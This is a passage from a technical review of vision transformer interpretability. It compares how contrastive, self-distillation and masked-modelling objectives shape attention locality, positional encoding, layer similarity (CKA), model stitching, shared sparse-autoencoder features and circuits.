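Weng and colleagues isolated the effect of iBOT's patch-level loss better than comparisons of published models can. They trained DINO with and without this loss at four sizes, from ViT-S to ViT-H, for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K. At each size, both versions used the same data, image augmentations, architecture, patch size and optimisation. Adding the loss improved classification, segmentation and object detection at all four sizes.

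The effect of adding iBOT's loss on local information depended on model size. In one test, the researchers cropped a tenth of an image's area, enlarged the crop and matched its patches to the most similar ones in the full image. A match was correct if it fell inside the cropped area. At the last layer, adding the loss lowered accuracy by 11.8 points in ViT-S and by 16.9 points, to 24.8%, in ViT-B, but raised it by 3.3 points in ViT-L and 4.0 points in ViT-H.

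Another test measured how well a linear map could recover colour, edges and texture from a patch token. Adding the patch-level loss changed little in ViT-S and ViT-B but lowered all six scores in the last layer of ViT-L and ViT-H. A ViT-L trained with both losses can therefore be better at locating a patch but worse at preserving its appearance than one trained without the patch-level loss.

SimMIM's masked loss makes patch tokens more distinct, but the ViT-B result suggests that not every masked loss does. The tokens also became less evenly spread over the available directions at every model size. Predicting learned targets evidently has quite different effects from predicting pixels. But the experiment changed more than the loss, since the student also computed its class token from a masked image. Training a model with masking but without the patch-level loss would separate the two effects.

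Weng and colleagues also tried Gram anchoring. In ViT-B, matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1% when the anchor was an earlier copy of the same model, and to 40.8% when it was a model trained without the patch-level loss. Neither anchor consistently improved matching in ViT-L. Gram anchoring can transfer only the relations between patches that the anchor already has, so it doesn't restore local information in general.

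### Locality and positional effect by layer and size

Yu and colleagues compared models layer by layer and found that attention in DINO depends less on the query as depth increases. In DINOv2 with registers, this dependence persists and is stronger than in any other model they compared. It is similarly persistent in DINOv3, but weaker. An image-level loss therefore does not always make attention collapse in late layers, although it did in the mixture of MoCo and SimMIM.

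This also limits the conclusion that masking with learned targets adds no variety to attention. Shi and colleagues used an already trained teacher whose attention had collapsed in the late layers. In iBOT and the large DINO models, the teacher changes as the student trains, so both can learn more varied attention.

Registers may account for part of DINOv2's high score, because the measure covers only attention between patches. On a grid of 196 patches, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the 3 by 3 neighbourhood of each patch has a mutual information of about 3.08. If a third of its attention goes to one shared sink patch instead, the value falls to about 2.05. If that third goes to a register, the calculation excludes it and rescales the rest, so the value stays at about 3.08. The remaining attention is equally local in both cases.

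Yu and colleagues regard the positional effect as the cause of local attention. The most useful comparison for this effect is between iBOT and DINO, which were both trained on ImageNet-1K and use learned absolute position embeddings. In the base-sized models, iBOT's keys have a strong positional effect, whereas DINO's have a much weaker one in the layer that is best for segmentation. iBOT's patch-level loss is a plausible reason for the difference, although other details of the training recipes may differ.

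DINOv3's keys are strongly positional in every layer. Its patch tokens also become strongly positional in the last layers, unlike those of DINO and MAE. The effect is greater in DINOv3-Large than in DINOv3-Base. When Yu and colleagues sorted the Large model's patch tokens into clusters, patches near the top and bottom edges ended up in the clusters for "ceiling" and "floor", whatever the image showed. In the Base model, this happened only near the bottom.

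Yu and colleagues did not expect this, because DINOv3 encodes position relatively. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's coordinates, rather than adding a position vector to each token. The product of a query and a key then depends on the offset between the two patches, not on where the pair lies. Each key still carries its own rotation, so keys taken after this step would show a positional effect by construction. The tokens are never rotated, so the result for tokens is more informative.

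A relative encoding can still reveal absolute position near the edges. A head that attends to the patch above has no such patch in the top row, so its output there will differ from its output elsewhere. This would fit the finding that the effect is concentrated at the edges in DINOv3-Large, but Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They suggest that the positional effect explains why DINOv3-Large does worse than DINOv3-Base when clusters of patch tokens serve as a segmentation. But Large does better than Base at matching corresponding points on two objects of the same kind, such as the ears of two horses, with a patch-token accuracy of 60.3% compared with 57.9%. Applying the network's final normalisation step to the last layer's tokens raised the segmentation score by more than 15 points in both sizes of DINOv3, far more than in any other model.

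Other families change differently with size, so more parameters do not make mixed-objective models uniformly more local or more positional. The tokens of DINOv2-Large without registers show a strong positional effect. Adding registers largely removes it but makes the segmentation noisier. iBOT shows a moderate positional effect at both sizes, and its Large version groups body parts such as heads and legs more consistently across people and animals.

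### Position and content in DINOv2's attention

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* splits patch tokens into positional and content parts to examine what DINOv2's queries and keys respond to. For example, if one entry of the token is 5 at the top of the first photograph and 1 at the bottom, and 7 at the top of the second and 3 at the bottom, the overall mean is 4. The positional part is then +2 at the top and −2 at the bottom, and the content part is −1 in the first photograph and +1 in the second.

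The method then breaks each head's query–key product into separate channels. For tokens $x_a$ and $x_b$,

$$q_a \cdot k_b = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x_a\cdot u_i)(x_b\cdot v_i)$$

Each channel $i$ has a direction $u_i$ for the query token, a direction $v_i$ for the key token and a strength $\sigma_i$. A channel might respond to the content of one token, such as an animal's eye, and to the position of the other.

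Content dominates attention in both DINOv2 with registers and the supervised ViT-B/16, but products that combine content with position make up a larger share in DINOv2. DINOv2 also spreads its attention over more channels. In both models, individual channels tend to specialise, with some responding almost only to content and others almost only to position.

The positional parts differ more visibly. They keep the layout of a flat two-dimensional grid through all of DINOv2's layers, while in the supervised model they shrink towards a single line by layer 5. A linear probe also identifies a patch's exact position more accurately in layers 5 to 8 of DINOv2 than in those of the supervised model, though accuracy falls to about 20% in the last layers of both. DINOv2's content parts also change more from early to late layers.

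The paper proposes that this combination of stable position and changing content underlies DINOv2's ability to recognise the arrangement of an object's parts. That is plausible, but the analysis is correlational. Removing the positional part and repeating the visual anagram test would test the proposal more directly. The split also counts anything typical of a location as position. For example, if most photographs are bright at the top, that brightness is assigned to the positional part even though it is image content.

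A large content–position term doesn't show that attention is local, and neither does a strong positional effect. For example, a channel that links faces to the top of the image would contribute to that term at any distance.

### What differs besides the loss

Published models differ in much more than their objectives. The table lists some of the differences between the usual base-sized versions. Its entries for training data and position encodings come from Yu and colleagues.

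| Model | Training images | Position encoding | Patch size (pixels) | Distilled from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1K | Fixed sine-cosine | 16 | No |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | Fixed sine-cosine | 16 | No |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K | Learned absolute | 16 | No |
| iBOT | ImageNet-1K | Learned absolute | 16 | No |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Learned absolute | 14 | Yes |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million | RoPE | 16 | Yes |

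The models also differ in their image distortions, which are much stronger for MoCo v3 and the DINO family than for MAE.

MoCo v3 and MAE match in every column of the table, so the main known difference between them, apart from the loss, is the distortions. DINO and iBOT also match in every column. The decomposition of attention into position and content is much less controlled, because DINOv2 and the supervised model differ in data, patch size, registers and distillation. Its results apply only to these two networks and cannot show the effects of self-supervised training in general.

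The difference between DINOv3 Base and Large is easier to interpret than the difference between DINOv3 and DINOv2, because the two DINOv3 models share the same data and loss. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have nearly the same basic loss but differ in data, position encoding, patch size and teacher size. Any of these could explain why attention is less local in DINOv3.

The cleanest comparisons come from experiments that train or modify a network specifically to change the loss: the mixtures of MoCo and SimMIM, the addition of Gram anchoring to a partly trained DINOv3, and Weng and colleagues' pairs of DINO models. Weng and colleagues did not measure attention distance or shape bias. Measuring both on their pairs would show whether adding a masked patch-level loss makes attention more local and changes shape bias.

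## What layerwise differences can say about shared circuits

Whether two vision transformers share a circuit depends on which of three things has to match: the function they compute (the same outputs for the same inputs), the steps they use to compute it, or the location of the components that carry out those steps, such as layer 4 in both networks. Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, or carry out the same steps in different places.

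Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that compute the same function in different ways. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One solution is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10. Another is to count duplicates, since a list of ten numbers without duplicates must contain all ten. They hard-coded six such solutions and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate.

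Language models can perform a task in the same steps while using different components. Sun and Toneva cite studies of sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Pythia models of very different sizes do this with a consistent circuit, but the larger ones need more components for it. GPT-2 models do the same task with a different circuit. An explanation of the steps in one Pythia model could therefore apply to a larger one, even though the list of attention heads would not.

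### What the measured differences predict

Attention distance and token frequencies predict little about the function a whole network computes, because two networks can differ in both and still give the same outputs. Behavioural tests are more relevant. High-frequency noise affects MoCo v3 and SimMIM differently, so the two networks with their classifiers do not compute exactly the same function.

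The measurements are more useful for individual stages. Detecting edges and comparing neighbouring patches help reduce both losses, so the early local operations are the best candidates for shared steps. Offset heads, which occur in all 20 models that Walmer and colleagues examined, fit this prediction. The late layers should match least, because MoCo's last layers produce a summary of the image, while SimMIM's turn features back into pixels. A layer where all patches have the same attention map also can't carry out steps that require each patch to attend to a different part of the image.

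Two networks can perform the same steps at different depths, so matching their components by layer number should often fail. For example, offset heads occur deeper in MAE and BEiT than in contrastive models, and SimMIM, which lacks MAE's separate decoder, starts decoding inside the encoder.

### What attention statistics leave out

These predictions assume that attention statistics show what the heads compute, but often they do not. Suppose one offset head copies content from the patch on the left, another copies it from the patch above, and a later step subtracts the copied content from the patch's own. Ignoring the edges of the image, both heads have an attention distance of 1, an entropy of 0 and a normalised mutual information of 1. In an image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, the first head produces a signal along the boundary and the second produces none. The first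 therefore helps to detect vertical edges and the second horizontal ones, even though all three statistics are the same.

Networks with different attention distances can also produce the same result. One network can fetch the content of a patch three positions to the left with one head in a single layer. Another can fetch the same content with three heads in successive layers, each attending one patch to the left, provided that the tokens in between preserve it. The attention distance is 3 patches in the first network and 1 in the second.

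Attention weights also do not measure causal effect. A large weight on a small value vector contributes little to a head's output. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to an adjacent patch whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a patch ten steps away whose value vector has length 5. The head's average attention distance is only 1.9 patches, but the distant patch contributes a vector of length 0.5 and the adjacent one a vector of length 0.09. Later layers may also make no use of the head's output. Testing whether a head matters requires an intervention such as activation patching.

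Averaging over a layer also hides differences between its heads. If eleven heads have a normalised mutual information of 0.1 and one has a value of 1, the average is about 0.18. A circuit may depend on that one head, as it might on the exceptional local heads in MoCo's third layer. However, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one model using different inputs may appear specialised without being different mechanisms.

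### Which layers matter for classification

Park and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer of MoCo v3 and SimMIM. SimMIM's accuracy is higher in the early layers and MoCo's in the late ones. MoCo's accuracy increases with depth, while SimMIM's peaks before the last layer and stays below MoCo's best.

The probes show where a linear classifier can read the class, but not which layers are hard to replace. To test this, Park and colleagues reset a few blocks of each pretrained network to fresh initial weights and then fine-tuned it. Resetting early blocks hurt SimMIM considerably more than MoCo. Resetting late blocks did little harm to SimMIM and generally more to MoCo, although the difference was marginal at the first depth tested. Park and colleagues ran each condition only once and used the same fine-tuning settings for both models, so small differences may not be reliable.

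The experiment measures how useful the pretrained weights are as a starting point for classification. SimMIM's late blocks may be essential for reconstructing pixels but easy to replace for classification. Resetting early blocks also changes the input to every later block, so some of the damage may come from pretrained late blocks receiving vectors unlike those they were trained on.

The most useful layer also depends on the task. Walmer and colleagues tested features from every layer without further training. The table gives the best of the 12 layers for three tasks: classifying ImageNet images by their nearest neighbours, tracking an object through a video, and matching points between two objects of the same kind.

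| Model (ViT-B/16) | Classification | Video segmentation | Point matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| DINO | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| MoCo v3 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| MAE | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| BEiT | 8 | 9 | 8 |

DINO and MoCo features peak at most one layer apart, but those of the two masked models peak three or four layers apart on every task. BEiT has to decode within its last layers, which probably explains why its features peak earlier. Matching layers by number can therefore fail even between two masked models of the same size.

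### Centred kernel alignment

To compare what layers represent, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be one network's vector for an image, and each row of $Y$ another network's vector for the same image. After subtracting the mean of each column, one computes $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$, whose entries are the dot products between all pairs of images. Then

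$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is proportional to $\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}$ in this linear version. CKA is 1 if the two networks arrange the images in the same way, and it doesn't change if one network's vectors are rotated or all multiplied by the same number. The two networks' vectors can also have different numbers of dimensions.

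CKA does change when individual features are scaled differently. Take four photographs and a feature $a = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ that marks the animals, along with a feature $b = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ that marks the outdoor scenes. One network stores $10a$ and $b$, and another stores $a$ and $10b$. The next layer can undo the scaling, so both networks can give exactly the same answers. But their CKA is

$$\frac{100 + 100}{10{,}000 + 1} \approx 0.02$$

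*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a general proof that networks that compute the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero. It lists unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features among the causes.

A high score can be just as misleading. Suppose a third network stores $10a$ and a feature $c = (1, -1, -1, 1)$ that marks photographs taken at night. Its CKA with the first network is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, because the large animal feature dominates the score. But a linear classifier on the third network's features cannot separate the outdoor scenes from the others.

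CKA can also miss positional information. If each row of $X$ contains all the patch tokens of one image, subtracting the column means removes whatever is the same at a given location in every image. This is the positional part of the tokens, to which Yu and colleagues attribute local attention. Two networks could therefore have a CKA of 1 even if only one of them had a strong positional part.

### CKA within one network

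*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* uses CKA to compare the representations of different layers within each network. The CKA between layers is about 0.9 to 1.0 in SimMIM and about 0.5 to 1.0 in the supervised DeiT. MoCo v3 resembles SimMIM on this measure, but its attention distances and entropies resemble DeiT's. How models group can therefore depend on whether one measures attention or representations.

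Layers that do different things can still have a high CKA, because each block adds its output to the existing tokens. If the addition is small, the CKA stays close to 1 whatever the block computes. The same researchers also loaded the pretrained layers in random order before fine-tuning. The masked model's average precision in pose estimation fell only from 75.5 to 75.2, while the supervised model's fell from 75.8 to 74.9. But the masked model's error in depth estimation rose by about 14%, from 0.382 to 0.434, and the supervised model's rose by about 18%. The masked model's layers are thus somewhat easier to rearrange than the supervised model's, but they are not interchangeable.

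Walmer and colleagues found more structure in the masked models. The layers of MAE ViT-B form two blocks of similar layers, divided near the middle of the network. In BEiT, the late layers resemble the early ones more than the middle ones, as expected if the network returns to local detail for reconstruction. Larger MAE models show the same pattern as BEiT despite having a separate decoder, which suggests that their last encoder layers also begin to decode.

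The pattern across the first 12 layers of MAE ViT-L resembles the pattern across all 12 layers of ViT-B. If these stages correspond, layer 12 would have the same function in both models, and the last 12 layers of ViT-L would have no counterpart in ViT-B. It would then be wrong to match layers by relative depth.

### CKA between objectives

*Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2022) compares ViT-B/16 models trained with MoCo v3, DINO and MAE, using 1,024 images. MoCo and DINO are very similar at matching depths, except in the last three blocks. MAE is much less similar to either. Its first quarter corresponds to the first half of MoCo and DINO, and its remaining three quarters correspond to their second half. The third block of MAE may therefore correspond to the sixth block of MoCo.

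The results for MoCo and DINO fit the prediction that late layers match least, but they don't show that the different losses are responsible. In *TextTeacher* (2026), three ViT-S models trained in the same way from different random starts were similar in the early layers but varied substantially in the deeper ones. A late-layer difference between objectives is therefore weak evidence about the objectives unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Adding a training signal from language made the deeper layers more alike across runs.

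For MAE and MoCo, the prediction about early layers is only partly right. Their attention layers are much less similar than their fully connected layers, and MoCo's early and middle attention layers do not resemble any attention layer in MAE. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the models attend to different kinds of features. The low similarity is a reason to doubt that the models share early attention steps, but CKA compares the output of all heads together, so it could miss a few matching offset heads.

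Walmer and colleagues describe MAE as more similar to the contrastive models. In the last layer, its patch tokens have a high CKA with those of MoCo and DINO. Its class token is as similar to theirs as to BEiT's, although no loss acts on it directly. The disagreement with Shekhar and colleagues may partly be a matter of emphasis, since both studies find that MoCo and DINO are the most similar pair. The two studies also used different images, and Walmer and colleagues compared the class token and the patch tokens separately.

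After fine-tuning for classification, MAE's layers become very similar to pretrained MoCo's. The attention layers, which differed most before fine-tuning, change the most. This agrees with the fall in SimMIM's mutual information after fine-tuning.

Measured similarity also depends on the images used. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compares the final representations of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The models group more clearly by training objective than by architecture or size, though objective and training data are closely linked in this sample. Across all model pairs, the CKA values on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.76 with those on another. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models have a low CKA, so high accuracy on the same task does not require similar representations.

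### Why representation and function can come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out mathematically how far representation and function can diverge. Their network has two layers and no nonlinearity, so its output for an input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

In a two-layer linear network, multiplying the first layer's weights $W_1$ by an invertible matrix $Q$ and undoing this in the second layer with $Q^{-1}$ leaves the output the same, but changes the hidden vector from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$. A rotation would preserve the similarities between the hidden vectors of different inputs, but most choices of $Q$ do not. For a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve the task perfectly while arranging the items' hidden vectors in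 the shape of an elephant. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden vectors but compute different functions, because their second layers can have different weights.

Some constraints remove most of this freedom. If the network also has to minimise either the size of its weights or the size of its hidden vectors and output weights, the similarities between its hidden vectors depend only on the training data. Representations must also reflect the task if the network has to resist noise in its weights, but not if it only has to resist noise in its input. Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of nonlinear networks.

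CKA may therefore be more informative for real networks than the elephant suggests, since training often penalises large weights. But even under these constraints, the representation depends on the task, and masked and contrastive training use different tasks. We would therefore expect a low CKA between MAE and MoCo, and it would not show whether they share some steps.

### Connecting the layers of different models

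Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. It joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trainable network, while the original weights stay fixed. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 24-layer DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 models, always joining them at the same layer number. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a dataset of satellite images.

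| Early layers → late layers | Joined at layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |

Accuracy is lowest when models are joined at early layers. This is weak evidence against the prediction that early layers match most, because accuracy also drops when Mai and colleagues join a model to itself, where the layers match perfectly. They suggest that early layers contain features specific to the pretraining method. But a trainable connection near the output can probably adapt to satellite images more easily than an early one, whose output must pass through many fixed layers.

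When Mai and colleagues trained the connection only to reproduce the target model's vectors where the models meet, the remaining error there was tiny, but the final features differed much more, especially when the models were connected at an early layer. A close match at one layer therefore doesn't ensure that later layers will respond in the same way.

Successful stitching does not prove that two models share computational steps. It shows only that the second model can use a translated version of the first model's output. Mai and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINOv3, but no model trained purely by masked image modelling, such as MAE.

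### Using representations to detect shared steps

Sun and Toneva developed a test in which representations can provide evidence about whether two models solve a task by the same steps. They start from a model whose circuit for the task is known and change components outside the circuit to make variants that still use the same steps. They then check whether a second model's representations are further from these variants than the original model's are. Their score is 1 if the two models are equally close to the variants on average, and 0 if one is always closer. Their distance measure allows any linear transformation, so it would ignore the unequal scaling that lowers CKA.

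In the number task, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. In the name task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

The method could in principle compare MAE with DINO, but it requires a known circuit in each model. Without both, a researcher cannot tell which components are safe to change.

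## Features and circuits compared directly across objectives

Very few vision transformers have a known circuit of the kind Sun and Toneva's test requires. Other groups have applied the same tool to several models and compared the features or circuits it finds. They compared supervised models, language-supervised models and the DINO family, but no purely masked model such as MAE or SimMIM.

### A shared dictionary of features

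Separately trained sparse autoencoders are hard to compare, because the tenth feature of one has nothing to do with the tenth feature of another. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by training a single dictionary for the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT supervised on ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder, which turns a patch token into a list of 6,144 numbers that are nearly all zero. Each also has its own decoder, which turns such a list back into a patch token. At every training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its tokens, and uses the result to reconstruct the tokens of all three models for the same images:

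$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\rVert$$

Here $A^{(j)}$ contains the tokens of model $j$, $Z^{(i)}$ contains the sparse lists computed from model $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder of model $j$. Because a list computed from SigLIP also has to predict DINOv2's tokens, training favours features that mean the same thing in every model.

The shared dictionary explains about 77% of the variance in DINOv2's tokens, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the supervised model's. Autoencoders trained on one model at a time explain about 80%, 70% and 70%, so sharing reduces the explained variance relatively little. These figures alone do not prove that the models have features in common, because some of the dictionary's features could apply to only one model. A list computed from one model also explains part of the variance in the other two, which is better evidence of common features.

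To find out which features the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted the patches on which each feature is active in each model. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of that total, the feature's firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln p_i$$

A feature active equally often in all three models scores 1. One active equally often in two models and never in the third scores ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63, and one active in only one model scores 0. More than 1,000 features score 1, a second group scores around 0.6, and few score below 0.2.

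Equal counts do not ensure that a feature responds to the same things, since it could be active on 100 patches in each model without a single patch in common. The co-firing proportion, a stricter measure, is the share of a feature's active patches in one model on which it is also active in both of the others. It averages 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the supervised model and 27% for DINOv2, and lies between 50% and 80% for roughly the 100 most important features.

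Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the supervised model share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. The co-firing proportion cannot show this, because it counts only patches where a feature is active in all three models. For a given feature, that count is the same for all three models, so a lower proportion in DINOv2 means only that the feature is active on more patches there.

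They also report that more widely shared features tend to be more important, with a correlation of 0.63 that rises to 0.89 among features with more than 1,000 shared activations. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured, because importance depends on a feature's average activation, and both average activation and the number of shared activations tend to be higher for features that are active often.

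Another check compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders trained on each model separately. Of the shared features, 38% had a close counterpart in the supervised model's own autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training uncovers features that separate training misses. But two autoencoders trained on the same model can also differ considerably, and we can't tell how low these percentages are without comparing two such runs.

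### Features particular to DINOv2 or SigLIP

The kinds of low-entropy features differ between models. Those active only in DINOv2 respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle, objects at different depths, and the corners and top faces of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these features to training that combines DINO's matching of different crops with iBOT's masked loss. DINOv2's much larger and more varied training set could also be responsible.

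Features active only in SigLIP often link an object to its written form, as would be expected from training on captions. One feature responds to star shapes and the word "star", and another to musical instruments and printed notes.

Such features are rare partly because of the method. A feature that exists only in DINOv2 cannot help to predict DINOv2's tokens from SigLIP's, so including it in the dictionary does little to reduce the loss. A feature can also be missing from a model's list even though the model has the information, for example if it represents perspective through several features at once. The dictionary covers only the last layers, so it cannot show whether the models compute a shared feature by the same steps.

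Models that share a feature can still prefer different spatial frequencies. Thasarathan and colleagues generated images that activate the same feature as strongly as possible in each model. For simple patterns such as curves and crosses, the images for DINOv2 contain larger shapes than those for the other two models, although DINOv2's patches are slightly smaller.

### Curve and position circuits

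*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines features throughout the network in a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer and labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In all three models, early features tend to respond to colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. Some early features depend on the patch grid. For example, one detects an L-shaped corner when it fits within a patch, but not when it is split across several.

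To connect features across layers, the method estimates how much a feature $u$ affects an outcome $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next layer:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

The outcome can be the score of a class, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. Suppose $u$ is 2 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 3 to the class score. The importance of the connection is then 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that most affect them, and so on back to the start of the network.

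The researchers tested these circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by keeping only each circuit's features and setting all others to their median values. The table gives the percentage of the class score that remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Model | Discovered circuit | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1 | 30.2 |
| DINOv2 | 85.1 | 27.5 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 27.0 |

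Removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its features in later layers by about 54% in each model, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

The outcome $m$ can also be the activation of a feature inside the network, which shows how the model builds that feature. In the supervised ViT, the researchers traced a feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in the first layer feed a line feature in the second. Line features feed a simple curve feature in the third, and line and curve features feed the final detector in the fourth. DINOv2 and CLIP also build curve features from lines at different angles.

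Position circuits are also similar. Features for particular rows, columns or patches combine into features for broader regions, which can then combine with other kinds of features. For example, a feature for the bottom of the image and a feature for objects together feed into a feature for background at the bottom.

These circuits fit the prediction that early local operations are the most likely to be shared. But the evidence consists of examples, with no score for how similar two models' circuits are, and the figures in the table are for class circuits, not these. The researchers also note that the path from contrast to lines to curves matches one found in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Perhaps almost any network trained on photographs learns this path. If so, MAE probably has it too, and finding it in CLIP and DINOv2 reveals little about the effect of their objectives.

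The method also averages every feature over all patches and treats attention as part of the connection between two features, so it discards the spatial information on which contrastive and masked models are supposed to differ most. A curve feature that collects lines from adjacent patches would produce the same diagram as one that collects them from across the image.

### Where CLIP and DINO have their strongest connections

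Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used cross-layer transcoders and found a clearer difference between CLIP and the original DINO. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block (the small network that follows attention) and predicts the block's output from a few active features. In the cross-layer version, features also help predict the outputs of later blocks.

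Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and decoder vectors, which it adds to the tokens at later layers. The dot product between one feature's decoder vectors and another's encoder vector therefore measures how strongly the first can activate the second. Many pairs have a large dot product but are rarely active together, so Chen and colleagues multiplied the dot product by how often the two features are active together. A pair with a dot product of 0.5 that is active together in 20% of cases then gets a larger weight (0.1) than a pair with a dot product of 2 that is active together in 1% of cases (0.02).

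Chen and colleagues then added up these weights for each pair of layers. CLIP has dense connections among its deep layers and relatively weak ones in its middle layers. DINO's strongest connections run between shallow and middle layers and involve low-level concepts such as colours and textures. In the supervised ViT, most connections are between adjacent layers, and a feature for "cat" already appears in layer 8.

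This result counts against grouping CLIP and DINO as one global, shape-oriented type. Both have global attention in their late layers, but they appear to combine concepts at different depths, and DINO's main connections involve the kind of cue that the early studies associated with masked models.

But the evidence is weakest for DINO. To check that the connections matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the activations of the ten most important concepts for a class with average values. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over 50 ImageNet classes.

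| Model | Intact | Random concepts ablated | Ten most important ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 66 | 22 |
| DINO | 76 | 73 | 62 |
| Supervised ViT | 70 | 66 | 44 |

Ablating the chosen concepts lowers DINO's accuracy by 11 points more than ablating random ones does. For CLIP, the difference is 44 points. Random ablation raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so an 11-point effect is not far above the noise in the test. Either DINO spreads its computation over more features, or the transcoder captures DINO less well. The second explanation is plausible because Chen and colleagues chose the transcoder's settings on CLIP and used them for every model.

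The weights also tend to be larger between features that are often active together, as colour and texture features may well be, so a strong connection between them does not show that DINO classifies by texture. Transcoders model only the MLP blocks, so the diagrams reflect attention only indirectly.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP's layers differently. The researchers examined how OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and a model they call DINO recognise icons that represent abstract concepts through metonymy, in which one thing stands for another closely related to it, as a flame can stand for anger. The model they call DINO is DINOv2, so it was also trained with a masked patch-level loss, unlike the DINO that Chen and colleagues studied.

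Ding and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer and traced circuits for 3,000 icons. To measure each feature's importance, they gave the final score a credit of 1 and passed it backwards in proportion to connection strength. For example, if two features feed the score with strengths of 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers then divided each feature's credit in the same way among the features that feed it.

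In OpenCLIP, the credit peaks in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and declines sharply after layer 6. DINOv2 has a broadly similar profile. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that CLIP's densest connections are in the deep layers and that CLIP differs clearly from DINO.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other. Chen and colleagues measured connections in general, using ImageNet photographs, while Ding and colleagues measured contributions to particular answers about icons. The studies also used different models. Passing credit backwards somewhat favours early layers, because they receive credit from the later features they feed. But if the layer profile changes this much with the method, it cannot yet reliably describe how language supervision or self-distillation organises a network.

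The icon study also leaves the question of shape and texture open, because it sorts features into perceptual, object, abstract and textual types, and the perceptual type includes colour, shape and texture. Perceptual features are the most common type in every layer of OpenCLIP, though the share of the other types gradually grows with depth.

### Circuits for printed words

The studies agree more on how the models process text in images. Some of Ding and colleagues' icons consist mainly of the concept's written name. For these icons, OpenCLIP has a distinct group of paths that begin with simple visual features and end with textual ones. Such paths are much less prominent in DINOv2.

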